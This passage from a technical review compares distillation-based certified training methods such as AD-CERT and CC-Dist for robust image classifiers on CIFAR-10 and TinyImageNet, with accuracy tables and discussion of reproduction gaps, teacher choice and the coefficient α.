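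The MTL-IBP baseline for AD-CERT was also well tuned, because *CTBENCH* tuned its methods by a grid search of up to 250 evaluations. Melis and colleagues started from the *CTBENCH* settings for MTL-IBP and did little further tuning. They mention lowering α only for MNIST at 0.1 and TinyImageNet, so on CIFAR-10 the two losses seem to differ only in the adversarial term. On TinyImageNet they also enlarged the attack region and changed the weight on the clean loss, so distillation may not explain all of the improvement there.

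Kaulen and colleagues ran a full search of the older methods, and some networks on the resulting Pareto fronts have higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, where AD-CERT was reported to have the best. Their SABR network, with 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy, beats AD-CERT on both without a teacher, and one of their MTL-IBP networks certifies 30.67% with only 0.31 points less standard accuracy. None of the networks quoted from those fronts beats CC-Dist on both accuracies on TinyImageNet, and none beats AD-CERT or CC-Dist on both on CIFAR-10. The distilled networks reached this level with far fewer training runs than that search used.

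### Distilling outputs or features

Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same codebase, teacher, training settings and verifier. They added RSLAD-CERT, which gives part of the distillation weight to the student's predictions on the unperturbed image.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
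| | RSLAD-CERT | 79.87 | 68.27 | 64.36 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 53.95 | 36.50 | 35.19 |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 41.39 | 30.90 | 27.14 |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

AD-CERT, which distills outputs, beats CC-Dist, which distills features, by 5.40 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, according to the AD-CERT paper's abstract. But CC-Dist reached 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments, 4.80 points more than in this reproduction. AD-CERT leads that original result by 0.60 points, so nearly 90% of the reported gap comes from CC-Dist's lower score in the reproduction. CC-Dist also did worse when reproduced on TinyImageNet, certifying 23.57% of images compared with 27.88% in De Palma's experiments.

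Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist may regularise too strongly, because it uses IBP bounds in the distillation term as well as in the loss. But an over-regularised network should have low standard accuracy and be easy to verify, and their reproduced CC-Dist network at 2/255 has the highest standard accuracy of the three and the highest accuracy under attack. Verification fails more often on it, leaving a gap of 10.17 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, compared with about 6.2 in De Palma's runs. The network seems to have been trained with too much weight on the adversarial loss, and a larger α might have fixed this.

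The teacher is one possible cause of the gap. The common setup used a teacher trained for 240 epochs at 2/255, while De Palma chose a 30-epoch teacher to benefit the student. Melis and colleagues tested four teachers at 8/255 but didn't run that test at 2/255. At 8/255, replacing a long PGD schedule with a short one raised CC-Dist's certified accuracy from 33.75% to 34.81% and AD-CERT's from 35.21% to 35.61%. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. BatchNorm is another possible cause, because De Palma's code computes its statistics from attacked images and the *CTBENCH* library computes them from clean ones.

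De Palma had also tried distilling outputs, but it did worse than distilling features. At 2/255, an output-based version reached 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy, against 81.55% and 64.60% for CC-Dist, and at 8/255 it was also slightly behind on both. Unlike AD-CERT, that version keeps CC-IBP's hard labels and compares the teacher's logit differences with the student's mixed ones, which already contain IBP bounds. Each paper reports better results for its own method, using its own code. The evidence for outputs over features is strongest at 8/255, where AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 0.80 to 1.46 points higher than CC-Dist's with all four teachers.

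### What the student needs from the teacher

The student has to be trained on attacked images during distillation. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP loss and trained a student to match the teacher on clean images only, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. With the KL term of AD-CERT, the student reached 41.64%. At 2/255 it reached 73.62%, slightly more than its teacher's 72.41%.

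The teacher, by contrast, works best when given the clean image. Giving it the attacked image instead lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.85% to 35.03% and its standard accuracy by almost two points. For CC-Dist, the same change lowered certified accuracy by about half a point at both radii.

It is less clear whether the teacher must be robust. At 2/255, De Palma found that an ordinary teacher lowered CC-Dist to 62.52% certified accuracy, below CC-IBP without a teacher. At 8/255, AD-CERT with an ordinary teacher still certified 35.37%, against 35.85% with a robust one and 34.80% for CC-IBP. Part of AD-CERT's gain might therefore come simply from training on soft labels. A run with fixed soft labels, such as 0.9 for the correct class and the rest spread evenly, would test this, but neither paper includes one.

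A more accurate teacher does not necessarily produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried a larger teacher, PreActResNet18, whose standard accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the CNN7 teacher's. Its student was worse on both measures, though the larger teacher had trained for only 30 epochs. The best of the four teachers for AD-CERT at 8/255 had the lowest standard accuracy, 73.55%.

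### The same mixing rule with a different result

The range of a loss does not determine its performance on its own. CC-IBP is already expressive, yet adding a teacher with the same mixing rule and the same α raised its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 1.76 points and its certified accuracy by 0.92 points.

De Palma added matching distillation terms to three other losses and averaged four runs of each. Each cell lists standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

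| Loss | 2/255, no teacher | 2/255, teacher | TinyImageNet, no teacher | TinyImageNet, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 63.21 | 81.69 / 64.09 | 41.20 / 26.37 | 43.85 / 27.26 |
| SABR | 79.38 / 63.54 | 81.22 / 64.33 | 41.13 / 26.46 | 43.92 / 27.31 |
| IBP-R | 79.55 / 60.84 | 80.96 / 61.74 | 41.10 / 25.95 | 44.19 / 27.02 |

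The teacher helps all four methods by similar amounts, and helps more than switching between the three expressive losses. Without a teacher, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR are within 0.2 points of each other on TinyImageNet. The same table supports the 2024 finding that the choice of formula matters little.

IBP-R is not expressive, and it was tuned more thoroughly here than in earlier comparisons. On TinyImageNet it matches the expressive losses to within the noise. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is still about 2.5 points lower than theirs, and De Palma didn't run it at 8/255 because of its poor earlier results there. Evidently a loss doesn't need to be expressive to do well on some benchmarks, but no non-expressive method without an adjustable verified loss has yet done well at both small and large radii.

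AD-CERT drops the guarantee at the lower end but keeps the adjustable coefficient α. Its best α on CIFAR-10 is 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, the same values that CC-IBP uses. Melis and colleagues also trained it on TinyImageNet with eight values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05. Certified accuracy was highest at an intermediate α, so the coefficient needs tuning just as it does in the losses that meet the definition.
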